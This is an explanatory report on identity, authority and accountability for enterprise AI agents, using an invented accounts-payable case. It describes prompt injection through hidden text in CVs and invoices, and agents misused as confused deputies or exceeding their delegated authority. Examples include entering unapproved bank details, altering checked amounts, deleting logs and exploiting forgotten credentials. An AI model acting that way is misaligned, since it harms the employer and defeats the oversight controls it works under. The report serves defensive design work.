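# What "safe to execute" means for enterprise AI agents: identity, authority and accountability

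## Agents, access rights and the controls a company relies on

An enterprise AI agent is software that does office work inside a company's computer systems on behalf of its staff. It may pay invoices, change customer records or deploy new versions of a program. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses the actions, and the agent carries them out with limited human supervision. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) define agents in nearly the same terms in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

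Companies already control who may do what through passwords, spending limits, second signatures and activity records. They developed most of these controls decades before AI agents, for people at keyboards and programs that did the same thing every time. An agent's action is safe to execute when it doesn't weaken these controls, so that the company still knows who acted, under what authority, and who is accountable.

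In the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six agencies from five countries advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. Paying suppliers is not a low-risk task. Yet Zhao and Lin (2026) observe in *DEPUTYBENCH*, a test of agents in simulated companies, that companies increasingly connect agents to their payment systems.

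### From a request to an action

A language model by itself only produces text. To turn it into an agent, a developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and an input format. When a task needs a tool, the model outputs a structured request with the tool's name and the input values. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers building on its Claude models, "the model never runs anything on its own". Other software, usually the customer's application, reads the request, runs the operation and returns the result to the model. This repeats until the model produces a final answer instead of another request.

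Each such request is a tool call. An agent settling an invoice might make one call to find the invoice, another to fetch the supplier's record and a third to submit the payment. The application can refuse a request before running the operation, which matters a good deal for safety. Without a check at that point, the application runs whatever the model's output requests. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer's application usually receives the response after the operation is complete.

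In the older arrangement that Zhao and Lin describe, a chatbot supplied an answer or a draft, and its user chose whether to act on it. Suppose a chatbot drafts a letter that offers a customer a refund of $900 when the right figure is $90. The clerk reads the draft and corrects the figure before sending the letter. An agent with access to the refund system can make the same mistake and pay the customer $900 before anyone checks the amount.

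Developers can choose whether a person must approve an agent's actions. The specification of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and call them without a new instruction each time. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, and it leaves the design of any approval step to the application's developers.

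An agent also differs from ordinary software in that it chooses its operations as it works toward a user's goal, so two runs of the same task may touch different systems. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that prepares a report from company records, which it can process on the company's own machines or send to an outside service. Both routes may produce the same report, but the second discloses the records to another firm, and permission to read them does not necessarily include permission to disclose them. Likewise, an agent can call any tool on its list, whether or not it has permission to do so.

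### The ordinary controls

Saltzer and Schroeder set out much of the vocabulary for that second question in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a tutorial on shared computers. Security engineers still use their terms.

Authentication establishes which principal is making a request. A principal is any person, agent or service to which a company can attribute an action or a permission. Saltzer and Schroeder call it "the unit of accountability". When a clerk logs in with a password and a code from her phone, the company authenticates her, but it has not yet determined what she may do.

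Authorisation is the decision whether a principal may perform a particular action on a particular resource. For example, a clerk may be allowed to open the invoice folder but not the payroll folder. Authentication and authorisation can fail separately. A thief with the clerk's password can log in as her even if every folder rule is correct, and a badly written rule can let the clerk into payroll even though the log-in identified her correctly.

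Most companies use roles, which are named sets of permissions that people hold because of their jobs, instead of writing these rules for each person. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of an airline. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply. A boarding agent can also print the full passenger list for his own flights. The airline might deliberately keep that list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to a manager at the right level. In setting these permissions, the airline also decides who should judge whether to release the list.

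Least privilege is the rule that a principal should have only the permissions its task needs. For example, a temporary worker who scans receipts gets access to the receipts folder but not the rest of the finance drive. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to programs as well as people, mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer people and programs to investigate after a misuse. The rule is harder to apply to an agent because, as Booth and colleagues point out, nobody may be able to predict at deployment exactly which actions the agent will need.

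Separation of duties prevents any one person from completing a sensitive process alone. For example, the employee who adds a supplier to the books does not approve its first payment. NIST, in its catalogue of security controls, gives the purpose as reducing the risk of malevolent activity "without collusion", meaning that a dishonest employee would need an accomplice. The second person's check also catches honest mistakes. Saltzer and Schroeder compare the computer version to a bank's safe-deposit box that opens only with two keys. The protection depends on different people holding those keys, and an agent with access to both halves of a process can remove it without anyone noticing.

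Software also needs credentials, such as access tokens, which are usually short-lived and specify what their holder may do. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (2022), a draft from the IETF, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, presents tokens as the replacement for the older practice of users giving their passwords to any application that acted for them. With a token, an employee can let a travel-booking service read her calendar for an hour without giving it her password or access to her email. An agent's credentials largely determine whether it is impersonating its user, by using the user's own credentials, or acting by delegation, with limited authority under its own name.

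The last control is the audit log, a record of which principal did what, and when. If a customer complains that someone looked at her file, the company can search the log for every employee who opened it that week. The log is only as reliable as the authentication behind it. If six people in an office share one login, the log records all six under one name. Saltzer and Schroeder also worried that a clever intruder could erase the traces, and they were reluctant to let records of a breach replace measures that prevent one.

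### The confused deputy

All of these controls can work as designed and still let through an action that nobody authorised. In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy told what he called "a nearly true story" about how this happens. It took place about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, which sold time on its computers.

Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler was stored in a directory named SYSX. Users could name a file to receive its debugging output, a report that helps to find errors in the code. Tymshare's engineers also had the compiler write statistics about the use of the programming language to a file in SYSX. To allow this, they gave it the "home files license", a special permission to write to files in its own directory.

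Tymshare also kept its billing information in SYSX, in a file named (SYSX)BILL. One user learned the name and gave it to the compiler as the file for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked that the compiler had permission to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output then overwrote the billing information.

The compiler wrote to the billing file using its own authority. The user had no right to write to that file, and a request under his name would have failed. The compiler had the right, but only so that it could store statistics. Hardy's explanation of the fault is that the program "serves two masters". It held some authority from the user who ran it and some from its licence, and it could not mark which of the two a given request relied on. The operating system checked only whether the compiler could write to the file. Hardy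 does not record whether the user meant any harm, and the explanation applies either way.

The obvious repairs did not work. The compiler could not reject every file in SYSX, because some users might have legitimate access to that directory. It could not carry a list of sensitive files either, because somebody would have to update the compiler for each new file. The code for debugging output was correct until an engineer granted the licence. Tymshare then added a command that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but soon found that some programs needed more than two.

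Hardy preferred a different design, in which programs use capabilities, unforgeable digital tickets that each identify a file and permit the holder to use it. The user must give the compiler a ticket for the output file, so a user without a ticket for the billing file cannot direct the compiler's output there.

An enterprise agent is in the same position as the compiler in Hardy's example, but it acts for more people. It typically has far broader access than any one of the employees it serves, as Zhao and Lin note, and an honest employee may ask for something she is not entitled to. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a case very close to Hardy's. A company gives an agent wide write access to its machines to install security updates. An employee outside the IT group asks it to apply an update and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". The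 agent does both, using the access it was given for updates to destroy evidence that the employee could not have deleted himself.

In another of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool connected to a procurement agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. Because a trusted agent performs the actions, the audit logs look legitimate, and the company is slow to notice.

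Agents are also easier to confuse than compilers. Hardy's compiler wrote its two kinds of output at fixed places in its code, which an engineer could find and label. An agent has no such fixed places, and it takes in text from many sources while it works. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in content the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, so that the agent follows them as if they came from its user. The attack works because a language model processes instructions and data as one stream of text, with no firm boundary between them.

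In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruiter's AI system to approve him for interview. David C compares this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Programmers have a reliable fix for SQL injection, but he thinks there may never be one for prompt injection, and he calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. If he is right, a company cannot count on an agent never being confused, so it has to limit what a confused agent can do. Hidden text isn't always needed, though, since the employee who wanted the firewall logs gone simply asked.

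### Maria's invoice

In this invented example, Maria is a clerk in accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers. Her role allows her to pay invoices of up to $10,000. A second person, her colleague Tom, has to approve any change she makes to a supplier's bank details, because anyone who can change an account number can divert a genuine payment.

The department has an AI agent that works through a service account, which belongs to software instead of a person. The agent serves senior staff as well as clerks, so the company has allowed this account to pay up to $250,000 and to edit supplier records.

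On a Tuesday morning Maria asks the agent to pay an invoice for $8,400. The sum is within her limit. The supplier's bank details changed on Monday. Suppose that the agent understands her perfectly and identifies the right invoice, the right supplier and the right amount. A good deal can still go wrong:

- Tom may never have approved Monday's change. The money then goes to whoever sent in the new account number, although Maria had every right to pay the invoice.
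- The payment system may apply the wrong limit. The request reaches it from the service account, so it checks the sum against $250,000 and not against Maria's $10,000. This invoice passes either way, but one for $84,000 would pass too.
- The agent may find that the new bank details still await approval and enter them itself, since its account can edit suppliers. The invoice gets paid, and the second person has dropped out of the process.
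- The invoice may contain hidden text with a different account number and an instruction to use it.
- The agent may open the supplier's confidential bank record before it has established that it may. Zhao and Lin describe an accounts-payable agent that does this, then discovers that the recipient has failed verification and correctly refuses to pay. By then it has already read the record.
- Tom may withdraw his approval while the payment waits in a queue. Or the bank's confirmation may fail to arrive, and the agent may send the $8,400 again. Zhou and Zhang warn of both problems, approvals that lapse before an action takes effect and retries that repeat one.
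- The audit log may contain only the fact that the service account paid $8,400. When the supplier rings a month later to ask where its money is, nobody can tell from that entry who requested the payment, or whether anyone did.

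## What "safe to execute" means

No standard defines "safe to execute". Standards bodies have defined many of its parts, such as authentication and separation of duties, but each company must decide when those parts are enough to let a payment through. The working definition below combines them, but no standards body has adopted it.

One concrete action is safe to execute at a given moment only if:

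1. the company has identified both the user and the agent;
2. the action lies within the user's authority, the agent's authority and the delegation from one to the other;
3. the business facts that permit the action hold at that moment;
4. the action that runs is the one that the company checked;
5. the record would let an outsider, such as an auditor, reconstruct what happened and why the company allowed it;
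6. rules that bind people still bind when an agent acts for them.

The definition covers one action at one time, so a company can't use it to certify an agent in general. The same agent may send a safe payment at 9:05 and an unsafe one at 9:20 because a supplier failed a check in between. The definition also covers the company's controls, not its business judgment. If Maria buys chairs at twice the market price, from an approved supplier and within her limit, the payment can meet all six conditions and still waste money.

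### One condition at a time

Maria's $8,400 invoice shows why the list has six conditions. In each case below, one fails and the other five hold.

Suppose that the agent takes payment requests from the department's shared inbox. Maria sends one, and the agent assumes that the sender is a clerk with the right to pay. The assumption is correct, and the mail server's logs would later confirm that Maria wrote the message. But the payment is proper only by luck, since the agent would have paid for anyone who could write from that inbox. The company had not identified the user when the money left. (For a payment that runs on a nightly schedule, with nobody at a keyboard, the user is the person who set up the schedule.)

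An agent can exceed its delegated authority even when both it and the user have permission to take the action. Maria asks the agent to pay this week's invoices. It does, then pays another invoice for $3,000 that is not due until next month. Maria could have paid that invoice herself, and the agent's account has the necessary permission, but she delegated only this week's invoices. The early payment leaves the treasurer, who planned the month's cash around the due dates, with less in the bank than she expected.

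Business facts are separate from anyone's authority. Maria may pay invoices of this size, but only for goods the company has received. The $8,400 is for forty chairs, and the warehouse has recorded the arrival of twenty. The number received is in the warehouse's records, not in her role or spending limit, and it changes with each delivery.

The fourth condition can fail even when the agent makes a helpful change. Suppose the company checks a payment of $8,400, but just before sending it, the agent notices a 2% discount for early payment and sends $8,232 instead. That may well be the right amount, and Maria would probably be pleased, but nobody checked it. The same gap would also let the agent change the account number.

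A company can also make a payment correctly and later be unable to prove it. Suppose the company deletes its detailed logs after thirty days, and the following spring an outside auditor asks why it paid this supplier. Maria thinks she remembers the invoice, Tom has left, and the bank statement contains only an amount and a date.

In the last case, Maria asks an agent to enter a supplier's new bank details. Tom has told the same agent to approve routine changes for him, which the company's delegation rules don't forbid. The agent enters the change for Maria and approves it for Tom. Both users are known, each step is within its user's authority, the new account number is genuine and the log is complete. But one agent has done both halves of a process that the company split between two people, so a single mistake or hidden instruction could now get through both.

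### Tests that are easy to mistake for it

A filter for harmful output would pass almost any payment request, including one that sends money to a thief's account. The request consists of a supplier number, an amount and an account number, none of which is offensive or dangerous to read.

Competence is not enough either. A marketing employee with no authority to make payments may ask the agent to pay an invoice, and the agent may do so without error. Greater skill can even make things worse, because a more capable agent may get around a refusal that might have stopped a less capable one. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agents and identity, warns that an agent with strictly limited authorisation may still gain more access by exploiting a vulnerability or finding a forgotten credential.

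A valid login confirms only the user's identity. If Maria lost the right to pay suppliers when she moved to the sales department on Friday, she can still log in on Monday with her usual password and code. An agent that works through its own service account may not detect that her authority has changed.

A company may not even know who is using a valid token. Many tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, and NIST points out that people often leave tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs. A contractor who finds the agent's token in a log file can send payments with it, and the payment system will accept them. NIST (2026) finalised guidelines in September on protecting tokens from misuse. Even if only the agent holds the token, a token that lasts an hour remains valid when the supplier cancels the invoice after ten minutes.

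The value of human approval depends on who gives it and what they are approving. Tom may carefully read a request for $60,000 and approve it, even though only the finance director has the authority to approve that amount. Approvers also often don't read requests carefully. NIST compares agents that ask too often to an attack in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person approves one without looking.

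Being reversible also does little to make an action safe to execute. If the agent enters the wrong bank details for a supplier and restores the old ones ten minutes later, a payment run may have gone out in between. Reading a confidential file changes nothing that could be reversed, but the disclosure has still happened. A transfer that the bank cannot recall is still safe to execute if all six conditions hold, though a company may sensibly demand stronger evidence that they do, because it can't reverse the transfer.

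### EBL-Core: from a decision to a single-use grant

In September 2026, Wu, Zhang, Wang and Deng published EBL-Core, probably the most developed formal account of this subject, in *From Intent to Execution Grant*. They work for Chengdu Havenlon Security Technology, so they may have a commercial interest in checks of this kind.

They ask what must hold before one exact and complete action, proposed by an AI agent, may receive the authority to run. They place the decision at what they call the execution boundary, the last point at which a company can refuse an action before it has an outside effect.

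Some ordinary authorisation software can already check exact amounts and recipients. Wu and colleagues accept this and expect companies to run EBL-Core on top of such software. They argue that two well-designed systems may still give different answers about what the company authorised. For example, one system may apply Monday's approval to a payment that the agent revised on Tuesday, while another blocks the payment. EBL-Core is a common set of rules for such cases.

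At its centre is a decision function:

Γ_K(P, I, x, Ev, Ctx, t) → (d, r, π)

The table lists each input and its value in an example from Wu and colleagues, in which a company's treasury wants to transfer USDC, a digital currency tied to the US dollar.

| Symbol | Input | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| K | Root policy: rules that everyday policy cannot relax | At most 10,000 USDC, from an enabled and funded account |
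| P | Operational policy: everyday rules, which may add restrictions to K | At most 9,000 USDC |
| I | Intent: a structured statement of what the user authorised | Up to 10,000 USDC from the treasury account to a recipient called Alice, within a set period |
| x | Candidate: the exact action | 7,500 USDC to Alice, with a fee of at most 25 units |
| Ev | Evidence | Proof that Alice is on the approved list, a snapshot of the account ledger, an approval record |
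| Ctx | Context: other facts that bear on the decision | Account enabled, balance of 10,000, version of the ledger |
| t | Time of the decision | A moment within the permitted period |

The function has three outputs. The decision d is either "allow" or "deny". The reason r comes from a fixed list, so two programs that deny the same action for the same cause will return the same reason. The derivation π shows how the decision follows from the inputs, and a separate program can check it.

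The function returns "allow" only if the inputs are well formed, the action fits the user's intent, both policies permit it, and every piece of evidence that either policy requires is valid. Each piece of evidence is classed as valid, unknown, missing, expired or in conflict. If the approval record is missing, or two records contradict each other, the function returns the same answer as if the approval had expired.

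The two policies combine in a way that protects the stricter rules. An action has to pass both, so the set of actions allowed under K and P together can never be larger than the set allowed under K alone:

Allow(K, P) ⊆ Allow(K, ∅)

A transfer of 9,500 USDC would pass the root policy in the example but fail the everyday one. If a manager raised the everyday limit to 12,000, a transfer of 11,000 would still fail, because the root limit is 10,000. The root limit holds only if the everyday policy cannot remove or reinterpret the evidence that the root policy requires, and this arrangement does not fix a bad root policy.

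The check must always produce the same decision from the same inputs. It may not use an undeclared clock, a network service or a language model. An agent therefore cannot get past the check by persuasion, but it may be able to corrupt something the check relies on.

#### Why the plan is not enough

Before a user's request becomes an action, the agent interprets it, makes a plan, chooses tools and fills in the parameters, and the request can change at each stage. Suppose Tom approves the plan "settle the furniture supplier's account", which doesn't specify the amount, the date or the bank account number. If the agent fills in the account number afterwards, Tom hasn't approved the detail that determines who gets the money.

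Wu and colleagues therefore require every parameter that matters to have one definite value before the decision. They don't accept a plan, a type of operation or a request with a blank in it. The system computes a short fingerprint from the complete action. Changing the recipient from Alice to Bob changes the fingerprint, so the old decision no longer applies. Likewise, the company's check of $8,400 would not have covered the $8,232 that Maria's agent then sent. Even a helpful correction, such as supplying a missing value, counts as a new action and needs a new decision.

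An agent's next step often depends on the result of its last one, so nobody can settle every parameter of a long task at the start. The company therefore has to make the decision again for each consequential action, shortly before it runs.

#### How an approval goes stale

Time passes between a decision and its use, if only a second or two, and the grounds for the decision may change. Under EBL-Core an approval becomes stale if:

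- any detail of the action changes;
- either policy gets a new version;
- the evidence changes, or a required item stops being valid;
- a relevant fact in the context changes;
- the action no longer fits the user's intent;
- the approval's period of validity ends;
- the derivation no longer checks out against the original inputs.

A stale approval means that the company needs a fresh decision, which may well be "allow" again. If Tom withdraws his approval while Maria's payment is waiting in a queue, the evidence has changed, so the system stops the payment. This works only if the withdrawal reaches the system that supplies the evidence.

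The rule is so strict that a new version of a policy makes the old approval unusable, even if the new version is tighter and the payment would easily pass it. In the treasury example, the context includes the account balance, so an unrelated payment from the same account would also invalidate a waiting transfer. A busy accounts department might therefore have to repeat many checks. Wu and colleagues leave measurements of speed and cost to later work, so it isn't yet clear how much of a burden this would be.

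#### The single-use grant

A decision to allow an action does not by itself let the action run. The system first records the decision, its inputs and its conditions in what Wu and colleagues call an Execution Release Contract. The contract states terms but does not authorize the action. A separate component may then use it to issue an execution grant, which carries that authority. The grant resembles Hardy's capabilities, or tickets, but is narrower because it covers one exact action and works only once.

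A new grant has the status "issued". It can then become "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", and it can never go back. When the agent tries to use the grant, the system checks the action and all the current conditions again. If these checks pass, it performs the action and marks the grant as consumed in one indivisible step. Wu and colleagues rule out a final check followed by a separate payment, because something could change between the two.

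A unique serial number on each grant would not be enough to stop the grant from being used twice. Two servers could receive the same grant at the same instant, and each could accept its number before getting a message from the other. To prevent this, one authoritative store has to put the requests in order. The first request to arrive uses up the grant, and the store rejects the second.

In Maria's case, the bank's confirmation never arrives and the agent sends the $8,400 again. With a single-use grant, the second attempt fails. But a consumed grant doesn't prove that the supplier received the money, as Wu and colleagues point out. If the agent then asks for a new grant, the system may issue one, and the company may pay twice. To prevent that, one of the policies would have to require evidence that the invoice is still unpaid. Making the check and the payment one indivisible step is also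 harder when the payment happens in a bank's computers and the check in the company's own. EBL-Core includes this requirement but doesn't specify how to meet it.

#### What the tests establish

Wu and colleagues wrote a small reference program for transfers and tested it. It returned the expected decision and reason in all 34 static cases, which covered correct, malformed and altered requests. It also passed 15 checks on the life cycle of contracts and grants, such as an attempt to use a spent grant. In each of 100 further trials, 32 requests tried to use the same grant simultaneously, and exactly one succeeded. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another tried to revoke it, and no transfer took effect after a revocation.

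During development, the tests also revealed an inconsistency between the program that makes decisions and a second program that verifies them. Both refused a request with an empty target, but one classified it as malformed and the other as a mismatch with the user's intent. Both programs were then changed to match the written format.

The rules are precise enough to program, and the program follows them. That is useful, but the test was far simpler than the work of a real accounts department. The researchers prepared every case themselves, for one type of transaction, and kept the grants in one program's memory. They also wrote both of the programs that had to agree, with some code in common. They describe the result as an executable specification and don't present it as a product ready for use.

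They are equally direct about what EBL-Core does not establish:

- Correct human intent. The system begins with a structured statement of what the user wants. If an earlier step misread Maria and put the wrong supplier in that statement, the system will faithfully protect the payment to the wrong supplier.
- True evidence. "Valid" means that a record meets the stated requirements. A warehouse worker may have recorded forty chairs without counting them.
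- The absence of other routes. An agent may have a second credential, or access to an administrative screen where nobody checks for a grant. The company has to find and close these routes itself.

The list also includes errors in the root policy and equipment that does not follow its commands. Of the definition's six parts, EBL-Core contributes most to the requirement that the action that runs is the one that was checked. It takes the user's identity as given, and it enforces rules on people, such as Tom's second signature, only if someone has written them into a policy.

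### Reach and judgement

One reader commented on NIST's post that ordinary access controls can't simply be extended to agents, because agents are probabilistic. "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission," the reader wrote.

This is largely right as a criticism of ordinary roles. An agent permitted to pay invoices of up to $10,000 can use that permission to pay the right supplier, the wrong supplier or the same supplier twice. In the post, NIST warns that agents with broad access may take unexpected paths to a goal and delete entire datasets in the process.

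Permissions don't have to be that broad, however. The more exactly a permission describes an action, the smaller the gap between what the agent can do and what it does. A grant to pay $8,400 to one account for one invoice leaves the agent to decide only whether to use it. NIST's post also mentions standards for finer permissions, including Rich Authorization Requests, which let an application request a specific permission instead of a general one.

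Checks always leave some discretion, because someone or something still has to choose among the permitted actions. Suppose forty invoices are due, there is money for thirty, and each payment would pass every check. The agent might pay thirty large suppliers and leave out ten small ones, two of which then go bankrupt. Checks on single payments would not have caught this, because each payment was acceptable on its own.

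Combinations of permitted actions cause a similar difficulty. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should judge the sensitivity of data an agent has combined from several sources, and whether the user is entitled to see the result. For example, a manager may be allowed to see the team calendar and the department's monthly total of sick days. An agent that compares the two may be able to tell her who was ill. EBL-Core evaluates one action at a time, so it would detect such a pattern only if the company had included the agent's earlier actions in the context and written a rule about them.

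Human employees have the same freedom, and Maria could also pay the forty invoices in a foolish order. The company accepts this because it hired her partly for her judgement, and she has to answer for how she uses it. The company can and should test an agent's judgement too, but some person will have to answer for the agent's choices. The objection is a good reason not to rely on permissions alone, but they are still useful because an agent with poor judgement does less damage with one exact permission than with a broad one.

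### NIST's unanswered questions

Exact permissions are hard to set because somebody has to decide on them in advance. In their February 2026 concept paper, Booth and colleagues asked the public how a company can apply least privilege to an agent if nobody can fully predict, at deployment, what it will need to do. An agent with too few permissions stops halfway through its work, but if the company allows enough for every eventuality, most of the permissions will go unused until an attacker or a confused agent finds them. Maria's agent, for example, may need to read supplier contracts twice a year, and it's hard to say whether it should have access to them for the other 363 days.

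The paper consists largely of such questions. Some concern identity, such as whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. Others concern authority, including how an agent might prove that it is allowed to perform a specific action, how it might convey the intent behind the action, and how to handle work "on behalf of" a user. Booth and colleagues also ask how to keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, how to trace an agent's actions back to a person's authorisation, and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection. Together, these questions touch on most of the six conditions. The US standards institute was still asking for answers, which suggests that they were not settled.

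The planned project covers agents inside companies and other organisations, where someone controls both the agent and the systems it uses. It excludes agents from untrusted outsiders. The paper suggests three possible uses to study: everyday office work, security analysis, and software development and deployment. Payments are not among them, although NIST later named financial transactions as an area where it is particularly important that nobody can deny an action afterwards.

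The comment period ran from 5 February to 2 April. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session listed for 10 November. NIST used the responses for *Back to the Future* in August, and *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher, Galluzzo and Clancy, 2026) continued the series on 27 October. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which runs the project, has also released a summary of the comments and now accepts new ones on a rolling basis.

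NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists the status as "Soliciting Comments" and describes a "potential" project, for which the centre has not yet built anything. The project would produce a practice guide, with example systems that the centre would build in its laboratories from commercially available technology. Companies that are connecting agents to their payment systems now will have to make their own decisions before the guide appears.

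The "SI" in the page's title stands for "super intelligence" and replaces the "AI" used in the February paper. Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that a White House order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace the older term, and that existing legal definitions stay unchanged for now. An "SI agent" on the project page is the same as an AI agent in the paper, and the new name implies nothing about its abilities.

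EBL-Core offers one partial answer to the question of least privilege. An agent could start with no authority to pay anyone and receive it for one payment at a time. The company would not need to predict which payments the agent will propose, but it would need rules for judging any payment it might propose. This is easier for invoices, which people have long had rules for, than for open-ended work such as repairing software.

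SpruceID, which sells identity technology, suggested in its reply to NIST that an agent which needs more than its current permissions should send a request to a human approver or another authorised agent. The request should make sense on its own, so that someone who hasn't followed the task can review it later. This would suit the supplier contracts that Maria's agent needs twice a year, but it would work badly for a task that produces fifty unexpected requests, because the approver would soon stop reading them. The approver can judge a request only if she knows which agent sent it and whom that agent is working for.

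## Identifying both the user and the agent

Whether a company can identify both the user and the agent depends mostly on the credentials the agent uses. Maria's agent could pay the $8,400 invoice with Maria's credentials, through the department's service account, or under its own name on Maria's behalf. The payment is the same in each case, but the choice of credentials matters a month later, when the company discovers that the money went to the wrong account and an investigator opens the payment system's audit log.

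### One payment, three log entries

If the agent uses Maria's credentials, the investigator finds this:

`Tue 09:14:07  user=maria  action=pay  invoice=5531  amount=8400`

This is impersonation. The payment system would have written the same entry if Maria had paid the invoice by hand. The investigator can tell that her credentials were used, but not whether she or the agent made the payment. If she denies making it, the entry neither supports nor contradicts her. Systems often log agents' actions this way, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. If the company discovers a fault in the agent, it can't list the payments the agent made, and it can't block the agent without locking Maria out too.

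If the agent uses the service account, the entry has a different name in it:

`Tue 09:14:07  user=svc-payables  action=pay  invoice=5531  amount=8400`

Now the investigator knows that software made the payment, but not for whom. She may be able to find out by matching the time of the payment to the agent's record of its conversations. That works if Maria was the only person using the agent at 9:14, but if five people had requests running, the investigator would have to guess. If other programs share the account, she can't even be sure that the agent made the payment.

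If the agent acts under its own name on Maria's behalf, the entry contains both:

`Tue 09:14:07  user=maria  actor=ap-agent  action=pay  invoice=5531  amount=8400`

This is delegation, so the investigator can ask Maria what she requested and ask the agent's developers how it chose the account number. She still can't tell from the entry whether Maria wanted this particular payment. The agent was acting under Maria's authority, but it may have misread her request or followed hidden text in the invoice.

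According to *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, a company can restrict an agent's impersonation of a user to certain actions, a short period or even a single use. Such limits reduce the damage from a faulty agent, but they don't help the investigator, because the payment system still can't distinguish the agent from Maria.

Many older payment systems can record only one name. For these, South suggests a gateway, a program that receives the agent's requests before the older system does. The gateway records the identities of both the user and the agent and passes the request on with the kind of credential the older system expects. The investigator has to compare the gateway's log with the payment system's, which is tolerable if both contain the invoice number.

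### The logic of acting for someone

The idea of a combined identity is much older than AI agents. Lampson, Abadi and colleagues developed a logic for it at Digital Equipment Corporation, a computer manufacturer, and built a working system based on that logic, which they described in *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (1992). They were dealing with requests that pass through several machines and programs before reaching a file, where the computer that holds the file has to decide whose request it is.

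Maria's request reaches a program through a keyboard, a network connection or an encryption key, so the computer has to infer that she made it. The logic expresses this with a relation called "speaks for", written A ⇒ B. If A speaks for B, whenever A makes a statement, we can believe that B makes it too. For example, the secret key on Maria's security card speaks for Maria. If an agent spoke for her in this sense, it would be impersonating her, because every request it made would count as hers.

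For everything in between, Lampson and colleagues use compound principals, which combine simpler ones:

| Expression | Meaning | In Maria's department |
|---|---|---|
| A as R | A acting in role R, with only part of A's authority | Maria as payments clerk |
| B quoting A, written B\|A | B reports a statement by A, perhaps wrongly | The agent reports that Maria wants the invoice paid |
| B for A | B acting on behalf of A, who has delegated authority to B | The agent for Maria |
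| A ∧ B | A and B making the same statement jointly | Maria and Tom |

"A as R" lets people limit their own authority by acting in a particular role. If Maria also administers the department's software, she can work only as a payments clerk when making payments, so that a mistake can't alter anyone's permissions. She could also delegate only her clerk's authority to the agent.

Quoting is weaker than delegation. An agent can claim that Maria said anything at all, and the claim alone gives it no authority. To turn quotation into delegation, both sides have to act:

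1. Maria says: (Agent | Maria) ⇒ (Agent for Maria)
2. Agent | Maria says: (Agent | Maria) ⇒ (Agent for Maria)

In the first step, Maria declares that when the agent quotes her, others may treat the request as coming from "the agent for Maria". In the second, the agent accepts. Lampson and colleagues require this acceptance because the agent is adding its own authority to Maria's, and it shouldn't do so by accident. Hardy's compiler did that when it used its own licence to write to a file that a user had named.

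The owner of a resource can then write rules for the combination. In the 1992 paper's main example, a file is open to "SRC-node as Accounting for bwl", meaning one of the research centre's computers running the accounting program for the user bwl. If either the program or the user is different, the request to read the file is refused. A payment system could use such rules to let Maria make a payment by hand but refuse the same payment from an agent acting for her.

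Delegations in this system last about 30 minutes and then need renewal. When a user logs out, her workstation destroys the temporary key it needs to renew them, so it can no longer act for her once the current delegation expires.

### Both names in one token

Modern systems can express "the agent for Maria" in an access token. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, the agent sends two tokens to the company's authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. One represents Maria and the other represents the agent. The server checks both and returns a new token for the payment system. Its contents might look like this:

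```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://payments.company.example",
  "exp": 1796116740,
  "sub": "maria@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "ap-agent" }
}
```

The first two lines identify the server that issued the token and the system that should accept it. The third is the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The "sub" field, short for subject, contains the user on whose behalf the agent is acting. The "act" field, short for actor, contains the agent. The payment system can copy both into its log. (The format can also list earlier actors when one system passes work to another.)

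The agent's own token is an optional part of the request. If the agent sends only Maria's token, the server has no actor to put in the new token. Any token the server then issues is for impersonation, so the investigator will not find the agent in the log.

Maria's original token may also contain a "may_act" field, which identifies who is allowed to act for her. The server can check the agent against this field before issuing a new token. The field and the agent's own token correspond roughly to the two steps in the 1992 logic, which are Maria's consent and a deliberate act by the agent.

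Under the standard, the exchange creates no lasting link between the old tokens and the new one, so if the company cancels Maria's token at 9:15, the agent's token may still work until it expires. The "act" field also doesn't tell the payment system what kind of actor it is dealing with. The actor could be a human administrator, as in the standard's first example. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026), an individual's proposal to the IETF, notes that existing standards give no consistent way to classify actors or represent them across different kinds of token. As a result, one vendor's system may be unable to interpret the actor information in another vendor's token.

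### Credentials that hide who acted

In practice, many agents don't have a token that names both the user and the agent. In its August 2026 post, NIST warned that companies were deploying agents with credential practices that security engineers had spent decades trying to eliminate.

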